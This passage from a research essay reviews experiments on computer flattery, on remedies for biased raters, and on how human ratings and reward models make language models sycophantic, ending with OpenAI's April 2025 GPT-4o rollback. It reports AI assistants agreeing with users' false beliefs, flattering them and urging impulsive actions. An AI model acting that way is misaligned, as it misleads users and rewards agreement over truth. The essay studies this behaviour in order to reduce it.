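Praise relaxed the students but did not detectably improve their ratings of the computer. Criticism lowered its friendliness rating to 3.69, even though the students had been told that the criticism was random too. With so few people, Miura and Nittono could easily have missed a modest benefit from praise. But the original experiment was even smaller, so there is no good reason to trust it more.

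Miura and Nittono also asked the students how far the feedback had reflected their performance. The average answer was 4.9 out of 10, although anyone who fully believed the warning should have answered near the bottom of the scale. Perhaps few people entirely believe that praise is random, even when an experimenter says so. The question may also have confused the students, since those who received no messages gave an average answer of 4.6.

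In Miura and Nittono's first experiment, a quiz with 72 students, students rated the computer that praised them as less responsible and thoughtful than the one that sent no messages (3.52 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). Some said the praise was hard to believe or made them angry, and Miura and Nittono suspect that they took it for sarcasm. People only hear sarcasm if they think the speaker intends something, so these students apparently attributed some intention to the computer.

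Other repeats also gave mixed results. Johnson and Gardner describe an experiment they published with Wiles in 2004, in which only people with a lot of computer experience responded to flattery. When flattered, these users were in a better mood, tended to believe the computer and rated its performance more highly. According to Miura and Nittono, flattery did not make them like the computer more. The finding contradicts the natural guess that mainly novices treat computers as people, but effects that appear only in a subgroup are often due to chance.

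Lee (2008) had people play a trivia game with a computer they knew could be wrong. According to Miura and Nittono, flattery made the computer seem more likeable and trustworthy but did not make people more willing to accept its suggestions. Chiasson had 33 adults and 39 children play the animal game with either praise or neutral feedback. Chiasson and Gutwin (2005) conclude from this and a similar experiment on teams that the computer's social behaviour had no significant effect on children and affected adults in only a few cases.

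Bracken, Jeffres and Neuendorf (2004) found in *Criticism or Praise* that a computer seemed more intelligent when it gave written criticism, and Nass and Yen report a similar result. Raters might therefore prefer a flattering answer when choosing the assistant they like, but not when choosing the one that seems more intelligent.

### Politeness after thirty years

In 1994, Nass and colleagues published one of the first CASA experiments. Students used a tutoring program and then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same computer gave it higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), as if they were being polite to it.

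In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

Heyselaar thinks the effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that commented on their work was new to them. On this view, people should still respond socially to chatbots, but only until they get used to them. This contradicts Reeves and Nass, who claimed that experience makes no difference.

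The original result came from ten students in each group, so it might also have been a fluke. A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, favours Heyselaar's explanation. It reports that adults under 30 no longer treat computers socially, while people aged 43 to 51 still do. Another possibility, which Heyselaar mentions, is that people now assume all computers share data and so were equally polite in both rooms.

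Flattery from a computer could still work even if the politeness experiment fails to replicate. People would be polite to a computer only if they reacted, at some level, as though it had feelings to hurt, but they can enjoy its praise without reacting that way.

### Praise that nobody means

The animal game leads to this prediction about AI assistants: **no belief that the machine means its praise is needed for praise to raise its ratings.**

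Suppose the assistant tells the person with the houseplant plan that they have a real instinct for business. Even if they are certain that it has no opinions, and have seen it give three friends the same compliment, they will probably still rate its answer a little higher than the same answer without the compliment.

One study of 41 students is weak evidence for this prediction, because it shows that the effect is possible but gives little idea of its size. The later experiments support an improvement in mood more strongly than an improvement in participants' ratings of the computer, but training depends on the ratings. The "random" praise is also only a rough model of a chatbot's praise, which responds to what the user wrote. A user can therefore doubt that a chatbot's compliments are sincere and still think they are accurate.

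*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) describes an experiment closer to present conditions, in which 224 people interacted with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either adapted its position to theirs or kept its own. The experiment did not vary what people believed about where the compliments came from. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated Fogg and Nass's test with a chatbot by telling users that its praise is automatic.

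Such a test would be easy to run. Everyone would receive the same advice on their own plan. For one group, the advice would open with a compliment that users believed was based on their plan. A second group would see the same compliment with a notice that a script adds it to every reply. A third would see a friendly sentence without praise, to separate the effect of flattery from that of mere responsiveness. Researchers should also ask whether users believed the notice. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Gordon's average, they would need about 165 people in each group.

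## Grading one's own essay: accountability, payment for accuracy and self-affirmation

If people respond to praise they know is random, a warning about flattery will probably not make raters fair. Psychologists and political scientists have tried stronger remedies: making people justify their judgments, paying them for correct answers, and having them write about something they value before judging an unwelcome argument.

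### Four experiments with essays

In *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement* (2002), Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues asked students to write a page on whether the United States should explore Mars. The students then graded their own essays from A to F on five qualities, including clarity and logic.

Before grading, some students learned that they would spend ten minutes defending every grade to Chris Becker, supposedly a graduate student who had won writing awards. They also put their first names on each page. The other students learned that their grades were anonymous and would go to researchers at another university.

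In all four experiments, students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves lower ones. The effect sizes in the table are calculated from the published test results.

| Experiment | Students | Average grade: accountable / not accountable | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scale 1 to 9) | 77 | 6.31 / 6.82 | 0.45 |
| 2 (scale 1 to 11) | 82 | 7.71 / 9.43 | 2.1 |
| 3 (scale 1 to 11) | 150 | 7.21 / 8.27 | 0.6 |
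| 4 (scale 1 to 11) | 115 | 7.09 / 7.79 | 0.4 |

The second result is hard to believe. A d of 2.1 would mean that about 98% of the students who were not held accountable graded themselves above the accountable students' average, although the procedure was much like the first experiment's. The other three results are a better guide to the size of the effect.

The later experiments examined why accountability lowered the grades students gave themselves. In the second, all the students knew that Chris would see their essays, so having a particular reader in mind could not explain the difference. Accountability also lowered grades among the half who thought Chris was still at high school.

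In the third experiment, some students had to justify their grades in writing but would stay anonymous. They gave themselves 7.94, which was not reliably lower than the unaccountable students' 8.27. Sedikides and colleagues concluded that people grade themselves lower only when others can connect the grade to them. But anonymity also seems to have made students feel less accountable. Only 28 of 49 in the anonymous group thought they would have to justify their grades, compared with 40 of 45 in the named group. The result held when the researchers adjusted for this difference, though a single yes-or-no question is a crude measure of how accountable someone feels.

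In the fourth experiment, some students heard that Chris was very judgmental and would assess every sentence, and others heard that Chris was relaxed and would form no impression at all. Students who had to justify their grades gave themselves 6.37 if they expected the judgmental reader and 7.78 if they expected the relaxed one, which is almost the same as the average for students who did not have to justify anything. So having to justify their grades made little difference unless students also expected criticism.

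Sedikides and colleagues think that people who expect criticism start thinking about their weaknesses, and a follow-up experiment, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, supports this. The evidence from the fourth experiment is less clear. The judgmental reader seemed to make students think about their weaknesses whether or not they were accountable, but only the accountable students lowered their grades. Students also reported these thoughts after grading, so giving themselves a low grade may have prompted the thoughts.

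Nobody else graded the essays, which is the biggest gap in the research. The lower grades may have been more accurate, or the students may have been too hard on themselves. They may also have kept a high opinion of their essays and only wanted to sound modest. The same doubt applies to ratings of an assistant, because a rater who wants to seem humble could give a low rating to praise that a good plan deserves.

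### When having to justify a judgment helps

Accountability can also leave a bias unchanged or make it worse. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability helps mainly when people learn of it before they form a view, when they don't know what their audience thinks, and when the audience asks how they reached their judgment, not just whether the result was good.

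Under these conditions, people have to think of objections the audience might raise, because they cannot simply say what it wants to hear. Tetlock calls this "preemptive self-criticism". The students in the essay experiments were in roughly this position, since they learned about Chris before they graded and did not know what Chris would think.

People tend to move towards their audience's view when they know or can guess it. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

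Paid raters answer to a company and learn from its guidelines what it likes. If the guidelines ask for a warm and encouraging tone, a rater can easily justify choosing the answer that praises the houseplant plan. If the company has just apologised for a sycophantic model, the blunt answer is easier to defend, even when the plan is good. Sedikides and colleagues suggest that accountability may also fail to curb inflated judgments when the audience is divided, because people can then count on some support.

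Accountability can also come too late, because people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments that defend what they said. Tetlock and his colleagues call this "defensive bolstering". Sedikides and colleagues expect the same of students who learn that they must defend their essay grades only after assigning them, but they did not test this. Raters are in the same position when they fill in a form where they first choose the better answer and then explain why.

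### Writing reasons before seeing the verdict

A better form would ask for reasons before a choice. The person with the houseplant plan would first list what a good review should check, such as where the estimate of a third comes from and whether the costs are complete. They would then read each answer with its overall verdict removed and note which points were sound, before seeing the verdicts and choosing. They would know from the start that a reviewer whose opinion they could not guess would ask about their notes.

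In the experiment by Sedikides, Horton and Gregg, writing down reasons made students slightly more modest about their good traits, but the procedure could fail in several ways.

The reasoning often reveals the verdict. An answer that discusses how many plants will die is unlikely to conclude that the plan is brilliant, so the user would soon know it was the critical one. The user may also leave drawbacks off the list because they overlooked the same drawbacks when making the plan. Writing the list first can help people apply standards evenly, but only the standards they already have.

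The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* describes benefits that experiments have found from reviewing people's reasoning, but also notes gaps in the research. One risk of such reviews is that raters learn to write notes that look thorough and then choose the answer they would have chosen anyway.

### Paying for correct answers

Payment can give people a reason to be accurate even when nobody will question them. Most experiments on this concern American politics, where people's answers to factual questions often favour their own party. Unemployment fell from 7.1% to 5.5% between 1980 and 1988, under a Republican president. Yet in a 1988 survey, only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had improved, compared with more than 80% of strong Republicans.

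Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people believe such answers. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked five questions about topics like the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some people received a dollar or two for each correct answer. In 2008, others received no money but saw a message, partly in red, telling them it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could.

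Prior and colleagues measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the person's party minus the percentage that were wrong in the other direction. Across both surveys, payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. The table shows the 2008 results.

| | Wrong, suits own party | Correct | Wrong, does not suit own party | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 |
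| Message about accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 |
| $2 per correct answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 |

The message reduced bias about as much as the money did, but it hardly increased the number of correct answers. People mostly replaced convenient mistakes with inconvenient ones. An appeal to raters could likewise reduce errors in favour of agreeable answers without reducing the total number of errors.

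The 2008 results are also weaker than they look because Prior and colleagues used one-sided tests, which test only for a fall in bias. With two-sided tests, neither reduction in 2008 would be statistically significant (p is about .06 for the message and .11 for payment). The reduction from payment across both surveys would still be significant.

The incentives helped only people who knew a fair amount about politics. Those who knew little could not give better answers even if they wanted the money. The effect was about half as large when the questions mentioned President Bush, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

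Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people for correct answers and also for admitting that they did not know. Payment for correct answers cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by slightly more than half, and adding payment for "don't know" narrowed it further. Many people had apparently been guessing in their party's favour and knew that they were guessing.

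Later experiments found smaller effects. Across 44 American studies, attempts to make people answer less as partisans reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about a quarter on average. Payment reduced it by about six percentage points of the answer scale, but requests for honesty or accuracy by only about two. The message in the 2008 survey may therefore have worked unusually well.

### What payment changes

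Suppose you ask two football fans whether the referee was right to award their team a penalty. One may know the referee was wrong but say "yes" out of loyalty. The other may say "yes" sincerely, remembering only the replay that made the foul look obvious. A £50 reward for the right answer could change both responses, because it would give the first fan a reason to be honest and the second a reason to remember the other replays.

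Political scientists disagree about which of these happens in surveys. The review *Partisan Bias in Surveys* concludes that differences between the parties' answers often do not reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their causes are hard to determine.

Some beliefs seem sincere. In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) tested whether people who said that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election really believed it. They asked respondents to be honest, used a method that hides individual answers, and let respondents bet on predictions that followed from the claim. Nearly all who endorsed the claim appeared to believe it. In the spring of 2025, Graham offered to pay people for correct economic forecasts in an experiment with more than 2,800 American adults. According to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after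 Trump win*, he found no sign that people had been misreporting their views.

*Expressive Survey Responding* argues that a less partisan answer probably reveals little about what people will do, because people often use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for their loyalties. If one claim becomes costly, they drop it and keep the loyalty. A rater who would lose money by calling the candid answer inaccurate might complain about its tone instead.

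Whether paying for accuracy improves ratings depends mainly on whether people could give a better answer. Payment may help if the user with the houseplant plan half suspects that a third of the offices is too many. If they are sure of the figure, they will bet on it and still mark the candid answer down.

### Bonuses for raters

A company could add comparisons in which one answer contains a known error. It would pay raters a bonus for finding the error and a smaller bonus for saying they cannot tell which answer is right. Raters would not know which comparisons carried a bonus, so they would have a reason to check agreeable answers as carefully as unwelcome ones.

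Paying raters for accuracy would probably not reduce flattery, because praise often has no correct answer to check it against. The company can check the price of a plant, but not whether the user has "a real instinct for business". It could pay raters for agreeing with a panel of experts instead, but raters would then try to predict what the panel likes, much as accountable people move towards the view of a known audience. The bonuses might therefore reduce factual errors in agreeable answers without making the answers less flattering.

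A cheaper method is to let raters express their agreement separately. People often call an opinion a fact when they agree with it. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, found that people do this less if they can first say whether they agree with the statement. A rating form could likewise ask "Do you agree with this answer?" before it asks "Is this answer correct?" However, people in the study became less partisan without getting better at telling facts from opinions, so raters might become less one-sided without finding more errors.

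### Affirming something else

Self-affirmation means reflecting on a value or strength unrelated to the threat. In theory, people defend some beliefs because they see them as part of who they are, so feeling secure about something else should reduce their need to defend themselves. In Chan and Sengupta's department store experiment, a self-affirmation exercise weakened the effect of flattery. Such exercises may also weaken the appeal of arguments that people already agree with.

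In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this with students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. In the first of three experiments, half of the 72 students wrote about times when a quality they valued, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The others listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. They all then read an invented scientific article that argued against their view.

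Students who had written about a quality they valued responded more favourably to the article and the researchers who had supposedly written it. But their opinion of the death penalty changed about as much as the other students' did (1.74 against 1.56 points on a 13-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

The second experiment used a stronger affirmation. Eighty students took a test of how well they could read people's thoughts from photographs, and half heard that they had scored in the top 5%. These students' views then moved 1.93 points towards the opposing article on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.25 points for the other students. About 62% of them moved at least two points, compared with 40% of the others.

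The affirmation in this experiment was invented praise. An assistant could do something similar by complimenting the user's writing before criticising their estimate. A tactful editor might do the same sincerely, but the compliment could raise an assistant's rating whether or not criticism followed.

The third experiment is the closest to comparing two answers. Sixty-four students with firm views on abortion read a debate between an advocate for each side. They then did the writing exercise and afterwards rated the advocates on qualities such as intelligence and reasonableness.

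| Average rating (1 to 9) | Without affirmation | With affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate who agreed with the student | 6.17 | 5.76 |
| Advocate who disagreed | 4.43 | 4.76 |
| Difference | 1.74 | 1.00 |

Affirmation reduced the agreeing advocate's lead by about two fifths. Students became harder on their own side (by 0.41) and kinder to the other (by 0.33). Cohen and colleagues emphasise that only the first change was significant, but the two are nearly the same size, so the experiment gives little reason to think that affirmation affected only one of them.

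The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also limited. Students who felt better about themselves showed less bias (r = −.31), while their mood made no clear difference. But the exercise raised their opinion of themselves only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = .09).

### Self-affirmation after the large replications

Self-affirmation became famous mainly through its use in schools. Columbia University's *Closing opportunity gaps, fostering belonging, building trust in classrooms and workplaces* reports that one self-affirmation exercise raised the grades of African American middle school students by 30%, an effect that lasted at least two years.

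Larger studies have been much less encouraging. Protzko and Aronson (2016) tried to replicate the benefit in schools and did not find it. Hanselman and colleagues (2017) repeated the exercise with the same procedures in a setting where an earlier large trial had succeeded, and also found no benefit.

The results are also mixed in politics, which is closer to judging arguments than grades are. Several small studies reported that affirmation made people less partisan, but separate research teams later tested various affirmation exercises on political attitudes and factual beliefs and consistently found little effect. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues each had 64 to 80 students, and some of their main results only just reached statistical significance, so they may have overestimated the effect.

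Affirmation can also do harm. *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (Sherman et al., 2009) mentions experiments in which it made people less open-minded in a negotiation or made them think less deeply about what they read. A rater who feels secure may see no need to read the candid answer carefully.

Self-affirmation has the weakest case of the three remedies, but a company could still try it by asking raters to spend five minutes before each session writing about something they value. The most likely failure is that the exercise would have no effect. Cohen and colleagues disguised theirs as a memory task, but raters who did it every morning would soon guess its purpose or write the same paragraph each day.

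### A prediction about when raters explain themselves

Accountability is the most promising remedy for praise because it does not require an answer key. The research on it suggests that **raters will favour flattering answers less if they must explain their reasoning before they choose, to a reviewer whose views they do not know, but not if they only have to defend a choice they have already made.**

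The prediction assumes that essay grades are a fair model for ratings of an assistant. Students who gave themselves an A risked looking vain in front of Chris. A rater who prefers an assistant's praise takes a smaller risk, because the praise came from the assistant and the rater only has to call it the better answer. Sedikides and colleagues also expect people with high self-esteem to be harder to influence, and most raters probably think fairly well of themselves.

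Researchers could test the prediction by having people choose between a flattering and a less flattering answer about their own plans. One group would just choose. A second would learn after choosing that they had to explain why. A third would know from the start that an unfamiliar reviewer would ask about their reasoning. A fourth would also know that the reviewer liked encouraging answers. The third group should choose the flattering answer less often than the other three.

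Independent experts should also judge the plans, a check the essay experiments lacked. The plans should include some that deserve praise. If accountable raters rejected praise for those plans too, accountability would only have made them harsher, and an assistant trained on their ratings might learn to criticise good work.

If accountability halved Gordon's average effect for flattery, people would choose the flattering one of two equally good answers about 54% of the time instead of 59%. The experiment would need about 2,000 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers would also need to check the thumbs-up clicks of ordinary users, who do not have to explain their ratings to anyone. Developers who cannot change how people rate can try to correct the reward model's scores instead.

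## From raters' preference for agreement to a sycophantic model

To correct a reward model's scores, developers need to know how raters' preference for agreement influences them and how training on the scores then affects the assistant. Researchers have studied both steps, starting with ratings an AI company had collected to train its own assistants.

### What raters rewarded in Anthropic's data

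Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had built to make its assistants more helpful. In each, a crowdworker had chosen the better of two answers. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs. Each feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. They then estimated each feature's effect on the crowdworkers' choices by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula, replacing the gap between two scores with the sum of each feature's value multiplied by its effect.

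The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, having more of any one feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56% at most. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored truthful answers, so agreeing with a user's mistake helped an answer by matching the user's beliefs but hurt it by making it less truthful.

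These are correlations, and answers that agree with the user may be better in ways the 23 features do not capture. The analysis also treats agreement the same whether or not the user was right.

### Polished falsehoods against corrections

Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous, and prepared three kinds of answer to a user who held each one. One agreed with the user and argued persuasively for the misconception. Another corrected the user and explained why. The third corrected the user without an explanation, such as "I don't think that's right."

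The preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive falsehoods that agreed with a user's misconception above unexplained corrections 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement, since almost any full paragraph looks more helpful than five words. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

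Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves. Their errors therefore show that a well-written falsehood can fool people who don't already believe it, which is a different problem from people liking to hear that they are right.

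The comparison also favored the falsehoods. Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 versions of each falsehood and kept the one that scored highest on a similar preference model, but they don't describe doing the same for the corrections. They also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. One of the hardest, that diets have got worse because of processed food, is at least debatable.

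Picking the best of up to 32 answers by the Claude 2 preference model's scores reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant increasingly tailored its feedback on a piece of writing to whether the user liked it, and more often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be its only source.

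### The same question with more data

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement with users. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. The grader's verdicts matched human judges' about 92% of the time.

The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and the share in which it was the less agreeable one. In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The last column gives the difference between the two shares for unsound claims about morality or relationships.

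| Dataset and raters | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, unsound moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data: crowdworkers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was reasonable. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a sound factual claim, larger than the dataset's average.

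Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that people generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them. But they point out that if most users in a dataset are right, and so deserve agreement, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly even when users are wrong. They did not test this by training models on the ratings.

### How training enlarges a small preference

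Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically what happens next. They consider a user with a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Only comparisons between one answer of each kind can teach a reward model to favour agreement. For each such pair, let p be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The bias statistic is then

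B = average of ln(p / (1 − p))

which is zero if raters are evenly split on every pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, ln(p / (1 − p)) is simply the gap between two answers' scores. If raters' choices fit that model, B is therefore the average lead in score that agreeing answers have over correcting ones.

Training tries to raise the assistant's scores without moving it too far from the model it started as. In the ideal case, the result is

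new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of optimisation. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher among agreeing answers than among correcting ones. When β is small, this just means that agreeing answers have the higher average score.

Suppose the person with the houseplant plan says that a third of the offices in town will sign up, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, and that all agreeing answers get the same score, as do all the others. Agreeing answers then score ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20 points, higher, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22.

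The model starts with a 30% chance of agreeing, which is odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. At strength 1 the odds rise to 0.52, a 34% chance of agreeing. At strength 5 they rise to 1.17, a 54% chance. A model that usually corrected the user now agrees more often than not, although the raters were almost evenly split. It would take about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split.

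The other rows of the table use the same formula with different starting points.

| Untrained agreement | Raters prefer agreement | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 2% | 55% | 2.4% | 5.3% | 13% |
| 30% | 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |

If a model almost never agrees with the mistake at the start, training has little agreement to amplify. The last row shows that the same process makes the model more candid if raters slightly prefer candour.

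These figures describe an ideal case with unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation. Real answers of the same kind also differ in quality, which can change the outcome.

### When most raters prefer agreement but it does not spread

Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer agreeing answers most of the time and still produce a reward model that scores those answers lower, on average, than other answers. This happens when a few agreeing answers lose by a wide margin.

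Suppose raters prefer agreement to any correction 60% of the time for nine in ten agreeing answers. The tenth tells the user to sell their house and buy plants, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Overall, raters prefer agreement 54% of the time. But if p is the probability that raters prefer a given agreeing answer, the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) is −0.09, because the strongly rejected answer outweighs the nine that are slightly preferred. Very weak training therefore makes agreement less common.

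In this example, however, the exception hardly matters. By the formula above, any drop in agreement is less than 0.1 percentage points, and at strength 1 agreement rises from 30% to 37%. Training soon removes the advice to sell the house but keeps the ordinary flattery.

A few excellent corrections offer better protection. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, which works through the costs and finds a cheaper supplier, scores 3. Raters would prefer agreement about 67% of the time. Agreement would rise from 30% to 34% at strength 0.5, then fall to 7% at strength 2, because stronger training increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers. Having some candid answers that are much better than flattery may therefore matter more than having raters prefer candour in most comparisons. But training can only make such answers more common if the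 untrained model sometimes writes them.

### Tests on reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. In some prompts, they added a user's mistaken guess to a factual question. For example, one user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and continued, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all of them with publicly available reward models.

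The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40% they gave agreeing answers the higher average score, which would push an assistant towards agreeing with the user's mistake.

They then had a different model answer the same prompts several times and kept the highest-scoring answer. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the scores had favoured it, and less common on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

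The experiment supports the second half of the argument, from scores to behaviour. It does not test the first half, because nobody measured which answers human raters preferred on these prompts. The reward models were also small. The agreeing answers may have scored well because of their encouraging style, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for. In at least one prompt, the user guessed that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" was blue, so there was nothing to correct.

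### Taking points off for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the score. Whenever the user holds a false belief, the developer subtracts a fixed penalty from every answer that agrees with it. The penalty should be just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than it was before training:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × score) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers)

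or zero if this is negative. In the worked example it is 0.20 points at any strength, which cancels the agreeing answers' lead and leaves the assistant agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the trained assistant least.

The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model had before this stage of training. It also requires a program that can detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. If that program is unreliable, the assistant might learn to endorse the estimate in ways the program misses, for instance by discussing suppliers as though a third of the offices had already signed.

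Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, though they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy.

### Whether raters should judge answers to their own prompts

A rater might favour agreement out of kindness towards the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important reason, raters should favour agreement most when they are the users themselves. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that assistants trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on ratings from outsiders. Likewise, in research on flattery, recipients tend to believe it more than observers do.

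They did not test the conjecture, and the other evidence is indirect. The largest preference for unwarranted agreement in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, 23.4 points, comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. In the same dataset, the overall preference for agreement was about twice as large for high-stakes claims as for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8). Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were only playing the part of a user, the preference was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (2.9 versus 12.5). One would expect this difference if people mind being contradicted mainly about their own affairs. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the contrast.

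People who rate answers to someone else's prompts may have no preference for sycophancy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 prompts that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had a language model make a more sycophantic version of each answer. Human judges who had not written the prompts chose the sycophantic version about half the time. With only 100 pairs, the study could have missed a real preference of several percentage points in either direction.

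### AI judges in place of human ones

Since the bias may come from people, Shapira and colleagues see a case for replacing some human ratings with written rules or AI judgments. But three commercial models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, more often than people did. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may judge differently.

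The instructions given to an AI judge can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony," the model wrote that the judge should reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

They then trained a small model with 20 such sets of criteria, and again with criteria that rewarded the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps of training, the first group of models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%. The gap had grown steadily during training, as Shapira and colleagues' formula would predict, but it was small, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions.

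### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a company training a model on users' approval and making it sycophantic. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. The company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second account, on 2 May, added that besides flattering people, the model had endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

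According to the second account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company has not published the weights, so this example of how it could happen uses invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores agreeing answers 0.2 points below candid ones, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal has 10% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.13 points lower overall, and training at strength 5 would reduce agreement from 30% to 18%. If users' opinions stay the same but the thumbs signal has 40% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.08 points higher, and the same training would raise agreement from 30%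 to 39%.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not reveal the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and launched the update.

The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same evidence as the training. It counted thumbs-up clicks and users' preferences between answers. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will pass this kind of trial and may pass it more easily than a candid one.

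OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would help only if flattery stops pleasing people over time, but in the department store experiments, a flattering shop became more popular after three days.

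The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. The update also changed the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, which the company says can sometimes make sycophancy worse. Similarly, in tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, with no further training.

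### Training on heart emojis

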